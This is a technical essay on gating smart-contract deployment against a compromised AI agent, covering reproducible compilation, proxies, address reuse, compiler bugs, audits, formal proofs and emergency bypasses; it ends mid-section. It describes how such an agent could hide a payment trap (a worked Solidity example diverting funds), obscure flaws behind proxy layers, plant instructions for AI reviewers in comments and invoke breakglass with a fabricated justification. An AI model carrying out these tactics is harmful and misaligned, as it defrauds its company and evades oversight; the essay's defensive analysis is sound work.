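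The gate can avoid most of its storage cost by storing only the "used" mark and, for each valid address, the runtime digest that the treasury needs. It can publish the rest of the record in an event log. This uses two storage slots instead of eight and saves 120,000 gas now, or 587,520 at the proposed prices.

Ruan and Zhang estimate that deploying AgentCity's main contract with its sub-modules takes about 825,000 gas, but they base their estimates on the number of storage writes. At 200 gas per byte, that amount would cover about 4,100 bytes of code and nothing else, so deployment probably takes much more gas.

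### When one source gives different bytes

The runtime check assumes that the deployed code equals the compiler's output byte for byte. Several ordinary features of Solidity break this assumption.

Immutable variables are set once by the constructor and never change. Solidity writes their values into the runtime code rather than into storage. The compiler leaves 32 zero bytes wherever the program uses such a value, and the creation code fills them in during deployment. Sourcify's *Verification with Immutable Varibles* shows a contract on a test network in which the zeros became aa36a7, the hexadecimal form of 11155111. If the payment contract keeps the supplier's address in an immutable variable, contracts for two suppliers have different code hashes, and neither matches the hash of the compiler's output.

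The simplest solution is to keep such values in storage, which takes an extra slot for each. Uniswap's pairs can share the same runtime code because each pair keeps its token addresses in storage. Alternatively, the rebuilders can run the creation code with the approved arguments on a simulated blockchain and sign the digest of the resulting code.

Libraries cause a similar difference. A contract can call a library that somebody has already deployed, and if the compiler doesn't know the library's address, it leaves a gap for it in the output. The service should put the address in the compiler settings, so that h(S) covers it and the output has no gap. The company also needs to check the library's code, because it will act on the payment contract's storage.

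The compiler also appends a hash of the contract's metadata to the bytecode. The metadata file contains the settings and the name and digest of every source file, so adding a comment or changing a folder name changes the final bytes without changing what the program does. Someone who honestly recompiles the same files from another folder can therefore get a different digest. Sending the compiler a single document with fixed file names, as the service already does, prevents this.

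### When different sources give the same bytes

The opposite problem, where different sources produce the same runtime code, is more dangerous. It can happen when the sources differ only in their constructors, because runtime code leaves the constructor out. Sourcify's *We Need to Talk About the On-Chain Metadata Hash* gives an example in which one line differs. One version makes "msg.sender", whoever called the constructor directly, the contract's owner. The other uses "tx.origin", the account that started the whole transaction.

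With the gate above, the difference determines who controls the contract. The agent's account starts the transaction and the gate creates the contract, so "msg.sender" is the gate and "tx.origin" is the agent. A compromised agent could show reviewers the first version and compile the second. The runtime code would be identical except for the metadata hash, and the agent would own the contract.

Sourcify is a public service that recompiles contracts from published source and compares the result with the code on the blockchain. Sourcify's *Matches* defines an "exact match" as one where the bytes agree, including the metadata hash, so the published files are the ones the author compiled. In a plain "match", everything agrees except the metadata hash. The "tx.origin" trick would get a plain match, which is a good reason to insist on an exact one.

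Before comparing the code, Sourcify replaces all immutable values with zeros in both versions. For Vyper, another contract language, it removes them from the end of the deployed code. It also allows library addresses to differ. A general service needs these exceptions, but a payment contract with a stranger's address in an immutable variable can still be an exact match, so the company has to read the values separately.

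A contract's runtime code can match the published source exactly, including the metadata hash, even though the published constructor never ran. An attacker can compile a clean source, copy the runtime code with its metadata hash, and write new creation code by hand that stores the attacker's address as the owner and then returns the clean runtime code. Sourcify therefore goes too far when it calls runtime code with its metadata hash the only foolproof basis for verification. Sourcify prefers runtime code because creation code isn't always available later. The gate doesn't have this problem, because it receives the creation code and hashes it before deployment.

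A Sourcify result is also useful to outsiders who don't trust the company's gate. By the end of 2025 Sourcify had verified 11 million contracts, and it shares its results with two other services in a common database. Its developers point out that someone who hacked the service could make malicious contracts appear verified, so a careful supplier should recompile the contract locally. The supplier also needs a reliable copy of the deployed code. Baek asked three separately operated providers for the code of each contract and checked that the copies matched.

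Sourcify has also run solc inside a zkVM, so a proof could eventually replace the signatures that the gate checks.

### How behaviour can change behind a fixed hash

The DELEGATECALL instruction lets a contract run another contract's code as if it were its own. That code can read and write the first contract's storage and spend its money. A proxy is a small contract that uses DELEGATECALL to run a second contract's code for every call it receives. The second contract is called the implementation.

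An upgradeable proxy keeps its implementation's address in storage, where an administrator can change it. Suppose the payment contract is such a proxy. The gate checks its code and lists it, and the treasury pays 10,000 into it. The administrator then replaces the implementation with one that sends everything to a stranger. The proxy's code hash hasn't changed, so every comparison with the record still succeeds.

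Some proxies have the implementation's address written into their bytecode, so nobody can change it. These are attractive for templates because, as Silva and colleagues note, deploying duplicate code costs as much as deploying new code, even though nodes store only one copy. A company with a thousand orders could deploy the payment logic once and create a 45-byte proxy for each order. At the proposed prices, storing each proxy's code would cost 68,850 gas, instead of 4.59 million for a full copy of the logic. The gate has to check both the proxy and the implementation, and confirm that the implementation isn't itself an upgradeable proxy.

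Layers of contracts also make review harder. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) used this to protect contracts from attackers who search for bugs with AI. They added proxies, factories and misleading storage values to 387 vulnerable contracts, while keeping the source public and the business logic unchanged. Three AI agents then identified the real cause of the vulnerability in 6.6% of cases, down from 23.5%. The agents often found the right contract but missed the flaw.

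A compromised agent could use the same layers to hide a trap from the company's reviewers, particularly if the reviewers are AI models. The gate could refuse any contract that contains DELEGATECALL, as AgentCity's automated audit does. If the company needs upgradeable contracts, it should make the gate their only administrator, so that every new implementation needs its own record.

Ordinary calls to other contracts can also be a risk. If the payment contract calls a second contract to check whether the goods have arrived, whoever controls the second contract decides when the money moves. Reviewers of S should therefore treat every outside address as part of the program.

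### How code could change at a fixed address

Until 2024, even the code at a fixed address could change. The SELFDESTRUCT instruction deleted a contract, and the CREATE2 instruction could then put a new one at the same address. CREATE2 computes the new contract's address from the creator's address, a chosen number and the hash of the creation code. Creation code that fetches the runtime code from elsewhere can therefore produce different contracts at the same address.

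In May 2023 an attacker used a variant of this method to take over the governance of Tornado Cash, a privacy application whose token holders vote on changes. The attacker proposed a contract that supposedly repeated the logic of an earlier proposal, but the contract also contained a function that could destroy it. After the proposal passed, the attacker destroyed the contract and deployed different code at its address. The governance system then ran this code by delegated call, which gave the attacker's accounts enough votes to control all later decisions.

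The attacker had created the proposal with the older CREATE instruction, which computes an address from the creator's address and a count of the contracts that creator has made. The attacker had deployed the creator, also a contract, with CREATE2. The attacker then destroyed the creator and deployed it again, which reset the count, so the next contract it made landed at the proposal's old address.

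The voters may well have reviewed the first contract properly. Condition 3 failed because the code no longer matched the hash they had checked. If the governance system had stored the code's hash when the vote began and compared it with the current hash before running the proposal, the attack would have failed.

*EIP-6780* (Ballet, Buterin and Feist, 2023) proposed a restriction on SELFDESTRUCT that Ethereum adopted in March 2024, according to *EVM Threat Models*. SELFDESTRUCT still transfers a contract's balance, but it now deletes the code only if the contract was created in the same transaction. Nobody can therefore delete a contract created in an earlier transaction and put new code in its place.

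The remaining exception makes it unsafe for the gate to accept contracts that others have already deployed. In a single transaction, an attacker could create a contract with CREATE2, have the gate check and list it, and then make it self-destruct. In the next transaction, the attacker could deploy different code at the listed address. The contract would need a way to self-destruct, which a compromised agent could include in S.

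The gate in the pseudocode avoids this by deploying each contract itself with CREATE. The gate's counter only goes up, so it never reuses an address. An attacker could still make a listed contract destroy itself in the transaction that created it, and any money the treasury later sent to the empty address would be lost. The treasury prevents this loss by checking the code hash itself, which uses about 2,600 gas the first time a transaction looks up the address.

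Other networks that run EVM bytecode set their own rules. MegaETH's *SELFDESTRUCT* now requires the same behaviour as Ethereum, but an earlier version of the network had a different restriction. A company should check its own network's rule before relying on a fixed address.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

A company that controls its own servers can enforce the rule more directly. Google (2019) describes Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks the software entering Borg, the system that runs Google's internal services. The check protects user data from insiders and from outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. A compromised agent is a similar threat because it also has legitimate access that it may misuse.

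In the process Google Cloud describes as of May 2024, an engineer other than the author reviews each change to the source. An isolated build system then compiles the code and signs a record of the sources, dependencies, build parameters and output digests. Each service has an identity, which it needs to reach data or other services, and a policy that specifies which code may run under that identity.

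Borg's central controller checks that each submitted job satisfies the policy before starting it and giving it the cryptographic certificate that proves its identity. The check applies even if the person submitting the job has permission to deploy. As with the company's treasury, the code has to be recognised before it can reach anything valuable.

Several details would improve a gate for contracts as well:

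- Command-line options and other settings go through the same review as code. These correspond to constructor arguments, which can misdirect a payment even when the bytecode is right.
- A change to the policy needs its own review, so one employee can't loosen the rule and then deploy under it.
- Google keeps the human-readable source for at least 18 months. A compromised agent therefore can't frustrate an investigation by withholding S.
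- A separate process checks running jobs against the current policy at least once a day and alerts the service's owners if a job no longer complies.

Google allows weaker policies for services without sensitive data, and allows the check to be bypassed in an emergency. It also sells a related product. Google Cloud says that each step of a pipeline signs a statement about the software, and that the system blocks deployment if a required signature is missing.

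### Package registries

Package registries, from which programmers download libraries, have a problem closer to a public blockchain's, because anyone can open an account and publish. PyPI, the Python registry, introduced "trusted publishing" in 2023. A project's owner names a code repository and a build workflow, which is a file of build instructions in that repository. When the workflow runs, the hosting service issues a signed statement identifying the workflow. PyPI exchanges this statement for an upload token that expires within minutes, so an agent has no long-lived token to steal.

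When PyPI introduced trusted publishing, it was an additional way to upload, and ordinary tokens continued to work. An agent with an old token could still bypass the workflow, which breaks condition 4. The JavaScript registry npm added trusted publishing in 2025 and lets a package's owners disallow tokens. Even then, a maintainer who passes two-factor authentication can publish by hand, so the agent must not control a maintainer's account.

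These registries identify the workflow by its repository and file name rather than by a digest of its contents. An agent that can edit the file can change the build and keep the approved name. The owner should therefore require another person's approval for changes to the workflow and for each release.

Trusted publishing also protects only packages that already have an owner, so it wouldn't have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from publishing a malicious package under a new name. Systems that install packages need their own list that names each approved package and the workflow that must have built it.

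## What correctly compiled code can still do

The deployment gate lets a contract receive the company's money only if an approved compiler produced it from a recorded source. The gate does not check what that source tells the contract to do.

### A trap that passes every check

Suppose the company accepts free source, and a compromised agent writes this function to release the payment:

```solidity
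function confirmDelivery(uint256 invoice) external {
    require(msg.sender == buyer && !paid);
    paid = true;

    address payee = supplier;
    // Older invoices settle through the clearing account
    if (invoice % 10000 == 7731) {
        payee = clearingAccount;
    }
    token.transfer(payee, amount);
}
```

Elsewhere in S, the agent has set the constant `clearingAccount` to an accomplice's address. When the goods arrive, an employee confirms delivery and enters the invoice number. If the number ends in 7731, the accomplice gets the money. Anyone who can influence the invoice number can trigger this payment, including the agent if it prepares the paperwork.

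The service compiles this source with the registered compiler. The three rebuilders do the same, get the same bytes and sign. The purchasing system also signs, because the constructor arguments contain the right supplier and amount, while the accomplice's address is in the code. Every digest matches the record, so the gate lists the contract and the treasury pays the money in. An attestation or a zkVM proof of this compilation would also be valid, and Sourcify would report an exact match.

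Random testing may not find the trap either. One invoice number in 10,000 triggers it, so 4,000 random tests have about a 33% chance of hitting it. If the agent makes the trigger depend on eight digits instead of four, the chance falls to 0.004%.

### The Vyper bug

A compiler bug can do similar damage even when the source code isn't malicious. On 30 July 2023, attackers exploited a bug in the compiler for the Vyper language to steal money from several pools on Curve, a token exchange. The pools were contracts written in Vyper.

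When one contract calls another, it pauses until the other has finished. During the pause, the called contract can call back into the first one, whose records may be only half updated. This is called re-entrancy, and it can make a contract pay out the same money twice. In Vyper, a programmer can guard against it by writing `@nonreentrant("lock")` above a function, which then cannot start while the lock is set. Functions that name the same lock are supposed to share it, so that none can start while another is running.

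Vyper versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 gave each function its own lock, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-39363*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows the effect in decompiled code from a pool, where the function for adding money checked storage slot 0 and the function for removing money checked slot 2. An attacker could therefore start removing money and, before that finished, call the function for adding it.

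Vyper's developers traced the bug to an earlier fix. In version 0.2.14, a lock could occupy the same storage slot as an ordinary variable, and in one project's contract it shared a slot with the management fee. The developers withdrew that version and rewrote the code that assigns slots, but they left out the lines that reused a slot when the same lock name appeared again. The mistake didn't show up in the compiler's storage layout report, which listed only one slot for each name.

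The bug went unnoticed from July to November 2021, partly because no test tried to enter one locked function from another. Version 0.3.1 fixed it, but the description of the first fix treated the extra slots as wasted space. The developers did not realise what the bug meant for contracts already in use and did not warn the projects that might be affected before the attack 20 months later.

Behnke (2023) estimated in *Explained* that the attackers took $70 million and that rescues by friendly hackers reduced the losses to about $52 million. Hacken, another security firm, put the theft at $69 million.

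A registered compiler hash would not have prevented this. The faulty versions were official releases, so a registry would have listed their digests and the compilation records would have been true. Rebuilders would have produced the same faulty bytes, and the checks for backdoored compilers would have passed, because the mistake was in the compiler's public source. The records could still have helped in November 2021, when anyone could have searched them for the three versions and warned the owners of the affected contracts.

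| | Trap in the source | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|
| Does B = C(S) hold? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a careful reader of S find it? | Yes | Only by knowing about the bug |
| What happens with a correct compiler? | The trap remains | The problem disappears |
| Can testing the bytecode find it? | Only if a test hits the trigger | Yes, if someone writes the right test |

If a compromised agent could choose Vyper 0.3.0, it could combine the two by writing a payment contract whose lock looks sound but doesn't work.

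### AgentCity's audit

Ruan and Zhang add an audit between compilation and deployment. One automated step checks the contract's structure, for example by looking for forbidden instructions and missing functions. Another compares the contract with the specification that the agents approved. For high-risk jobs, a human adjudicator then receives the results and the full bytecode, and must sign before the contract can go into use.

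They list eight kinds of manipulation and estimate how often the human step would detect manipulations that get past the automated steps. The second column of this table applies each kind to the payment contract.

| Manipulation | Example | Automated steps | Estimated human detection | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: forbidden instructions | The contract runs a stranger's code through DELEGATECALL | Catch it | Not needed | Eliminated |
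| M2: missing access control | Anyone can release the money | Catch it | Not needed | Eliminated |
| M3: altered task graph | Payment no longer waits for delivery | Catch it | Not needed | Eliminated |
| M4: missing function | The buyer has no way to reclaim the money | Catch it | Not needed | Eliminated |
| M5: hidden branch | Certain invoice numbers pay an accomplice | Miss it | 30–50% | Critical |
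| M6: skewed parameters | The deadline passes before the buyer can inspect the goods | Catch some cases | 40–60% | High |
| M7: unbounded loop | An attacker lengthens a list until payment needs more gas than a block allows | Miss it | 20–40% | High |
| M8: re-entrancy | The contract pays before it records the payment, so the recipient can call back and collect again | Miss it | 40–60% | Medium |

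"Eliminated" is too strong if the agent writes its own source. The table lists SELFDESTRUCT, DELEGATECALL and CREATE2 as forbidden instructions but omits CALLCODE, an older instruction that also lets another contract's code act on the caller's storage. The access-control check looks for a condition called `onlyAuthorized` on each function that changes the contract's state, but an agent that writes the source can define that condition so that an accomplice passes. Both gaps are easy to close for templates, because people write the templates.

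M5 to M8 are harder to automate because the checker has to understand what a function does. For M5, Ruan and Zhang estimate the chance that a hidden branch survives the whole audit. It passes both automated steps with certainty, and human reviewers detect it with probability d, which they put between 0.30 and 0.50:

P(survives) = 1 × 1 × (1 − d) = 0.50 to 0.70.

They call this unacceptably high for critical infrastructure.

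### Problems with the estimate

Ruan and Zhang give no measurements to support their range for d, so it is a guess. It may also be too generous to the reviewers they have in mind, who need a bachelor's degree in computer science and ten hours of training. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this is not enough to find a hidden branch, which takes skill in decompiling bytecode. Human review is mandatory only for high-risk jobs, and if nobody reviews a contract, a hidden branch survives with probability 1.

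The estimate also assumes that both the agent and the compilation service are compromised. That makes sense if the agent can only fill in a template, because somebody else then has to insert the branch. But the company can catch this attack without reading any code, since the rebuilders will get different bytes when they compile S.

An agent that writes its own source can put a trap in it without help from the service, and recompiling won't expose the trap. The estimate therefore leaves out the case in which human review matters most. Detection could be better than 30–50% in that case, because the trap is in the Solidity source and can be read without decompiling. AgentCity's audit still gives the adjudicator the bytecode. Once the gate has established that B = C(S), the company can show its reviewers the source instead, which is probably the compilation rule's most useful contribution to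 reviewing.

### Several independent translators

As one remedy, Ruan and Zhang propose having several agents separately translate the approved specification into a contract. The contract is deployed only if enough of them, such as two out of three, produce identical bytecode; otherwise, people investigate.

Three agents can plausibly produce identical bytecode from a template, because copying in the same values gives the same text, and the same compiler turns that text into the same bytes. But an ordinary program can also copy in the values and then compare each one with the approved proposal, so the extra agents add little.

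When agents can write the source freely, two honest ones will almost never write the same text. If one declares the supplier before the amount and the other does the reverse, Solidity usually puts the two variables in different storage slots, and the bytecode differs. Even a different comment changes the metadata hash. So nearly every contract would go to the investigators, who would have three programs to read instead of one. They could run all three on the same inputs and compare the results, but that would expose the invoice trap only if one of the inputs ended in 7731.

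Even when identical bytecode is achievable, the protection depends on how independent the translators are. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being compromised, and compromised models all insert the same trap. With three different models, the chance that at least two are compromised is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The table shows how this changes when translators share a model.

| Models used | Chance the trap passes if two of three must agree | If all three must agree |
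|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Two translators share a model | 10% | 1% |
| All three share a model | 10% | 10% |

If two translators share a model, they always agree with each other and the third can't outvote them. The company is then no safer under the two-of-three rule than with a single translator.

Different models can also fail together, since all the translators read the same specification and a prompt injection hidden in it may work on several of them. Ruan and Zhang have a formula for a similar problem, in which agents who check each other's work make the same mistakes. With probability ρ they all behave alike, and otherwise they behave independently. Applied to three translators with different models, it gives

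ρ × 10% + (1 − ρ) × 2.8%.

If ρ is 0.3, the trap passes 5.0% of the time, almost twice as often as with full independence. Translators are better at catching honest mistakes, because two agents that misread the specification are less likely to produce the same wrong bytecode.

### Proofs that bytecode follows a specification

A formal proof covers every possible input, including the ones that set off a trap. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, had AI agents prove that the bytecode of real contracts behaves as a specification says it should. Their system, EquiVM, works as follows:

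1. A script translates the contract's source into a draft specification in Stele, a language that resembles Solidity but has a precise mathematical meaning. An agent fills the gaps the script leaves, such as inline assembly.
2. The agent runs the specification and the bytecode on the same random inputs, corrects any differences, and then compares the two function by function.
3. An agent writes a proof that every run of the bytecode has a matching run of the specification, with the same return values and the same final balances and storage. The match is called refinement.
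4. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects the result.

The proof concerns the bytecode itself, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

The agents succeeded on all 35 contracts that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou report, with 11,146 lines of source in total. One was the main contract of Uniswap v4, which is close to the largest size Ethereum allows. The researchers measured the work on nine contracts in detail, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

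| Measure | Result for the nine contracts |
|---|---|
| Time to write each proof | 6 to 35 hours |
| Human prompts per proof | 1 to 6; four proofs needed only the initial one |
| Time for Lean to check each finished proof | 4 to 46 minutes |
| Time to write each specification (seven contracts) | 1 to 5 hours |
| Cost of the evaluation | One month of two subscriptions at $200 each |

The subscriptions had a flat rate, but a company that pays by the token could face a much larger bill, since the longest proof used about 700 million input tokens, most of them cached. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also interrupted some of the work, and one proof took three sessions because they blocked it repeatedly.

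The smallest of the nine contracts had 3,865 bytes of bytecode and took about six hours to prove. The payment contract is slightly smaller, so a proof might delay each custom contract by most of a working day. A template would need only one proof, because the theorem covers every value a deployment can give the immutable variables. Later changes take less time to prove. One contract's proof had taken 18 hours, and the agent repaired it in under two hours after small edits to the source, though repairing it after a switch to Solidity's other compilation pipeline took 11 hours.

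Writing the specifications also exposed a compiler bug, something hash checks cannot do. In two contracts, the agents noticed that replacing an array in storage could leave old data behind in rare cases. This was a known Solidity bug, and both contracts had been deployed with affected compiler versions. The random tests had missed it. The researchers recompiled the contracts with fixed versions before proving them. The same process would probably have exposed the Vyper bug, because bytecode that used two locks could not have matched a specification with one shared lock.

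### Who writes the specification

EquiVM would not, by itself, expose the trap in the payment contract. Its script drafts the specification from the source, so the specification would also include the rule that sends the money to `clearingAccount` when the invoice number ends in 7731. The bytecode follows that rule, and Lean would accept the proof. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou point out that a mistake in the specification can't make a false statement about the bytecode provable, but this doesn't rule out the fraud, because here the statement describes the fraudulent bytecode accurately.

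Someone other than the agent therefore has to say what the contract should do. The company could write the whole specification, but one requirement may be enough. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou demonstrate this on a simple token contract. They first proved from the specification alone that the total supply always equals the sum of everyone's balances, then used the refinement proof to carry this over to the bytecode. The final theorem doesn't mention the specification.

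For the payment contract, the company could require that money leave only to pay the supplier the agreed amount after the buyer confirms delivery, or to refund the buyer after the deadline. The agent could then write the specification and both proofs, and the company would need to read only its own requirement and the definitions used in it. An agent that had included the invoice trap could not complete both proofs. A requirement about who receives money may be harder to prove than one about a token's supply, because the payment contract pays through a second contract, whose behavior the proof must also cover.

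Several problems would remain even with a good requirement:

- **Gas.** The proofs place no condition on runs that exhaust their gas. If `confirmDelivery` contained a loop that always ran out, it would satisfy any specification and the money would stay locked up. M7 therefore needs a separate check.
- **Event logs.** Stele does not model them, so a contract could log a payment to the supplier that it never made. Any software that relies on the log would be wrong.
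- **The EVM model.** The proofs are only as good as the mathematical model of the EVM behind them. Two proofs got stuck because the model returned nothing for memory reads of 264 bytes or more, and the researchers had to fix it.
- **A hostile prover.** EquiVM lets Lean run some large calculations as compiled code and accept the answers without a full proof. Lean also lets a file replace the compiled version of a function, so a compromised agent could try to make such a calculation return a false answer. The company should forbid these replacements, supply the theorem and the EVM model itself, and take only the proof from the agent. It should also check that the bytecode in the theorem has the digest h(B).

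### Human and AI review

A company that doesn't use such proofs has to rely on reviewers, and even a company that does must have someone check the requirement.

Reviewers miss well-known mistakes that nobody tried to hide. In an early version of AgentCity's pseudocode, a function returned an agent's deposit before deleting the record of it, which is the re-entrancy mistake in M8. A reviewer noticed, and Ruan and Zhang corrected the function. They then checked the other contracts for the same mistake and reported no more cases. But the `releaseStake` function in the published pseudocode also sends an agent the money before deleting the record, so the agent could call back during the transfer and collect again.

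Deliberate traps are probably harder to find than accidental mistakes, because the attacker can test them first. A compromised agent can run the usual analysis tools and AI reviewers on its own source and submit only a trap that all of them missed. Detection rates for accidental flaws are therefore likely to overstate how well a reviewer would do against such an agent. Huang and colleagues came somewhat closer to this situation when they hid flaws from AI agents behind extra layers of contracts, but nobody had designed the flaws themselves to look harmless.

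More reviewers help if they don't all miss the same things. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing the hidden branch, and one objection is enough to stop deployment. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

With a correlation of 0.5 in Ruan and Zhang's formula, the chance falls to 59%. If three copies of the same AI model always give the same verdict, the chance is 40%, no better than with one copy.

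The company can also make traps easier to notice by removing comments and replacing the agent's variable names with neutral ones before anyone reads the source. In the payment contract, this would remove the harmless-sounding explanation about older invoices and the name `clearingAccount`. Removing comments also protects AI reviewers from instructions that the agent may have planted in them. Reviewers can then check which term of the purchase order each condition implements, and they would find no term that sends invoices ending in 7731 to a different address.

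The company can estimate its own reviewers' detection rate by planting harmless traps among real submissions and counting how many the reviewers catch. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewers catch 12 out of 30 traps, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. If they catch 40 out of 100, it runs from about 31% to 50%, which is roughly the range that Ruan and Zhang assume without a trial.

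## Updating, withdrawing and testing the service

Reviewers who find a trap in a contract can reject that contract. But a fault in the compiler casts doubt on every contract it has produced, and the company then has to change the registry.

### Admitting a new version

A new version of solc has a new digest, so the gate rejects its output until the registry lists it. A careful admission has five steps:

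1. The service's operator proposes a registry entry, which the gate doesn't accept yet.
2. People outside the operator's team rebuild the compiler, as for any entry. They also compile some of the company's existing sources with both versions and run the results on the same inputs, because the bytecode itself will normally differ.
3. A waiting period begins, during which any approver can object. A change to any field restarts it.
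4. The approvers activate the entry, and the rebuilders install the new version.
5. The old version stays approved for a few weeks so that orders in progress can finish. After its end date, the gate refuses new deployments that rely on it.

Contracts from a version that has merely reached its end date remain valid, because nobody has found anything wrong with it.

AgentCity has no waiting period, so a new service counts as registered immediately. The right length for one depends on what the company loses by waiting. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the proposed compiler is rigged, and that a rigged compiler would cost the company $10 million. Suppose also that people who examine the entry find such a problem after ten days on average, at a constant rate. The chance that they have still missed it after T days is e^(−T/10). If each day of waiting costs c dollars, the expected cost is

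100,000 × e^(−T/10) + cT,

which is lowest at T = 10 × ln(10,000/c).

For a routine release that costs $100 a day to delay, the best waiting period is 46 days. If the old version has a known bug and each day of exposure costs $5,000, the best wait falls to 7 days. At $10,000 a day or more, the formula gives a wait of zero. An attacker could exploit this by publicising a bug in the old compiler to rush a rigged one into the registry.

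The company can avoid this by withdrawing the old version immediately and still making the new one wait. The only harm from a day of waiting is then that the company can't deploy some contracts, and fewer are blocked if the registry also keeps an older version without the bug.

A waiting period helps only if somebody examines the entry during it, and it offers little protection against honest mistakes. The Vyper bug went unnoticed for about four months, so a 46-day wait would have ended before anyone noticed it.

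### Finding what a faulty version produced

Suppose somebody finds a serious bug in version 2 of the compiler, which the service has used for four months. The company withdraws that version's digest from the registry. The gate looks up the compiler at every deployment, so the withdrawal also blocks records that all the parties have signed but nobody has used. Contracts already on the blockchain keep running the faulty bytecode.

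The registry should have a separate status for each digest, because a single minimum version number is too crude for withdrawing releases. *Kettle* suggests that recipients accept listed releases from a chosen version onwards. Raising that minimum removes all the older releases, including sound ones, and it can't remove a faulty release that is also the newest.

The company searches the gate's compilation records for version 2 and finds 240 contracts. Those with money inside hold $10,000 each.

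| Contracts | Number | Money inside | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already paid out | 150 | None | Mark their records as revoked |
| Listed but not yet funded | 20 | None | Take them off the list and deploy new ones |
| Upgradeable, with the gate as administrator | 25 | $250,000 | Recompile the source with a sound version and switch to the new code |
| Buyer and supplier can cancel together | 30 | $300,000 | Cancel, recover the money and deploy new ones |
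| No way to change or cancel | 15 | $150,000 | Wait for delivery or the refund deadline, and avoid the faulty function where possible |

The company can replace 75 of the 90 contracts still in use, but the other 15 can't be changed. To decide where to start, it can search the archived sources for the feature that triggers the bug. If only 4 of the 15 unchangeable contracts use it, $40,000 is at immediate risk rather than $150,000. A joint cancellation clause in every template would make the next withdrawal easier.

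Attackers can run the same search, because the records are public and a withdrawal reveals which version to look for. The company should prepare its cancellations and upgrades before it announces the withdrawal. Until then, the service can stop using the version without a public explanation.

A search by compiler digest is reliable only if the records are true. If the gate relied on the operator's signature alone and somebody stole the key, a false record could name a sound compiler. The company then has to recompile every source recorded since the theft and compare the bytes. At three seconds each, recompiling 1,000 contracts takes 50 minutes. In *Deploying Code*, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues recommend including a timestamp in build records so that people can invalidate old builds later. But a thief can backdate a timestamp, so the company should use the date each record reached the blockchain.

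Tracing would be harder in Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity. It logs one event with the service and the input's digest, and another with the output's digest, but neither event includes the deployed contract's address. Somebody would have to hash the code of every deployed contract and look for matches. People can search the audit log by agent, task or date, but the listed search fields don't include the service.

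### Who may withdraw a compiler

In AgentCity, only the agent that registered a service owns it and can withdraw it. The Codifier must use one particular compilation service, and the management contract won't send work to a withdrawn service. That service's owner, or anyone who steals the owner's key, can therefore halt all compilation with one transaction. The pseudocode has no function for reversing a withdrawal. A human adjudicator can edit the Codifier's permissions, but none of the published functions changes the list that names its required service.

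Because only the owner controls the service, nobody else can withdraw a faulty one if the owner refuses to act or has lost the key. The adjudicators could revoke the Codifier's role, but that would also halt compilation.

A better arrangement separates suspension from withdrawal. Any one approver can suspend a compiler version immediately, but the suspension ends after 72 hours unless two of the three approvers confirm a withdrawal. Suspending the same version again requires a second signature. One malicious approver can therefore block a version for at most 72 hours, and the service can use another approved version in the meantime.

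The automatic end is risky because a faulty compiler comes back into use if the other approvers are away, so those approvers need deputies. AgentCity is more cautious with the freezes it imposes when an adjudicator's decisions look suspicious. After 72 hours, running jobs may finish their current step, but new jobs remain blocked. AgentCity also lets one adjudicator trigger an emergency stop, but at least two must sign to clear it.

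### When the service doesn't answer

A service that produces good evidence about its compilations can still become unavailable. *Kettle* explicitly excludes availability from its protections because the host can refuse to start a build or stop it halfway.

Requiring more parties to sign makes outages more frequent. The gate for the payment contract needs five signatures. If each signer is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of the time, so the company can't deploy anything for a total of about 18 days a year. If each party adds an equally reliable backup that fails independently, that drops to about four hours a year. But the backups also need signing keys, so there are more keys that could be stolen.

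Before AgentCity assigns an ordinary task, it requests the digest of the service's running code. If the service doesn't reply within two seconds, AgentCity treats this as a mismatch and blocks the work. A mismatch costs the service's owner 500 units of its deposit, so an honest owner could apparently lose money over a slow connection. Adjudicators can raise the limit to ten seconds at most, which is too short for a service that starts a fresh enclave for each request. Starting one took about 42 seconds in Hugenroth and colleagues' prototype.

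Some systems let work through instead. Google Cloud explains how to search the audit logs of Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's servers, for "fail open" events, in which the check meets an error and doesn't block the deployment. This may be acceptable for a website that its owner can restore, but with the payment contract, an attacker could crash the check and collect the money before anyone read the log.

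Other work can continue while deployment is blocked. When AgentCity's blockchain is unavailable, services keep working on tasks they have already received, and the system holds back the results. After 30 minutes everything stops until a human authorises a restart, and if nobody does so within two hours, the system cancels the job. A compilation service can likewise keep compiling while the blockchain is down and submit the results later.

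Templates reduce the problem further because their bytecode already exists. If the gate accepts the rebuilders' signatures once per template rather than once per order, the company can keep deploying payment contracts while the compiler is offline.

### An emergency route

If the compilation service is down, the company may still need to replace a faulty contract before attackers empty it. An emergency route lets it deploy a program without the usual record. Work can then resume, but the route also allows the direct deployment that condition 4 rules out.

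Google has such a route for its internal servers, partly in case the deployment check itself fails. According to Google Cloud, a developer who uses it must submit a justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

Google also sells this feature to customers, under the name "breakglass". Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that users turn it on with an annotation in the deployment request. A compromised agent that can write deployment requests could add the annotation itself. In Cloud Run, the error message for a blocked program comes with a Breakglass button, and the command-line version takes the justification as text (Google Cloud documents both). Having to give a reason may make a person hesitate, but a language model can write a plausible one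 in seconds.

Most of the safeguards on breakglass apply after it has been used. The system logs every use, even if the program would have passed the check, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. A detector described in Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* also reports deployments that use breakglass as possible threats. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may use emergency procedures to bypass the check, but consider logging and auditing a sufficient remedy. This is reasonable for a server that its owner can shut down, but an audit can't recover an irreversible payment.

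An emergency route for the payment contract therefore needs stricter conditions:

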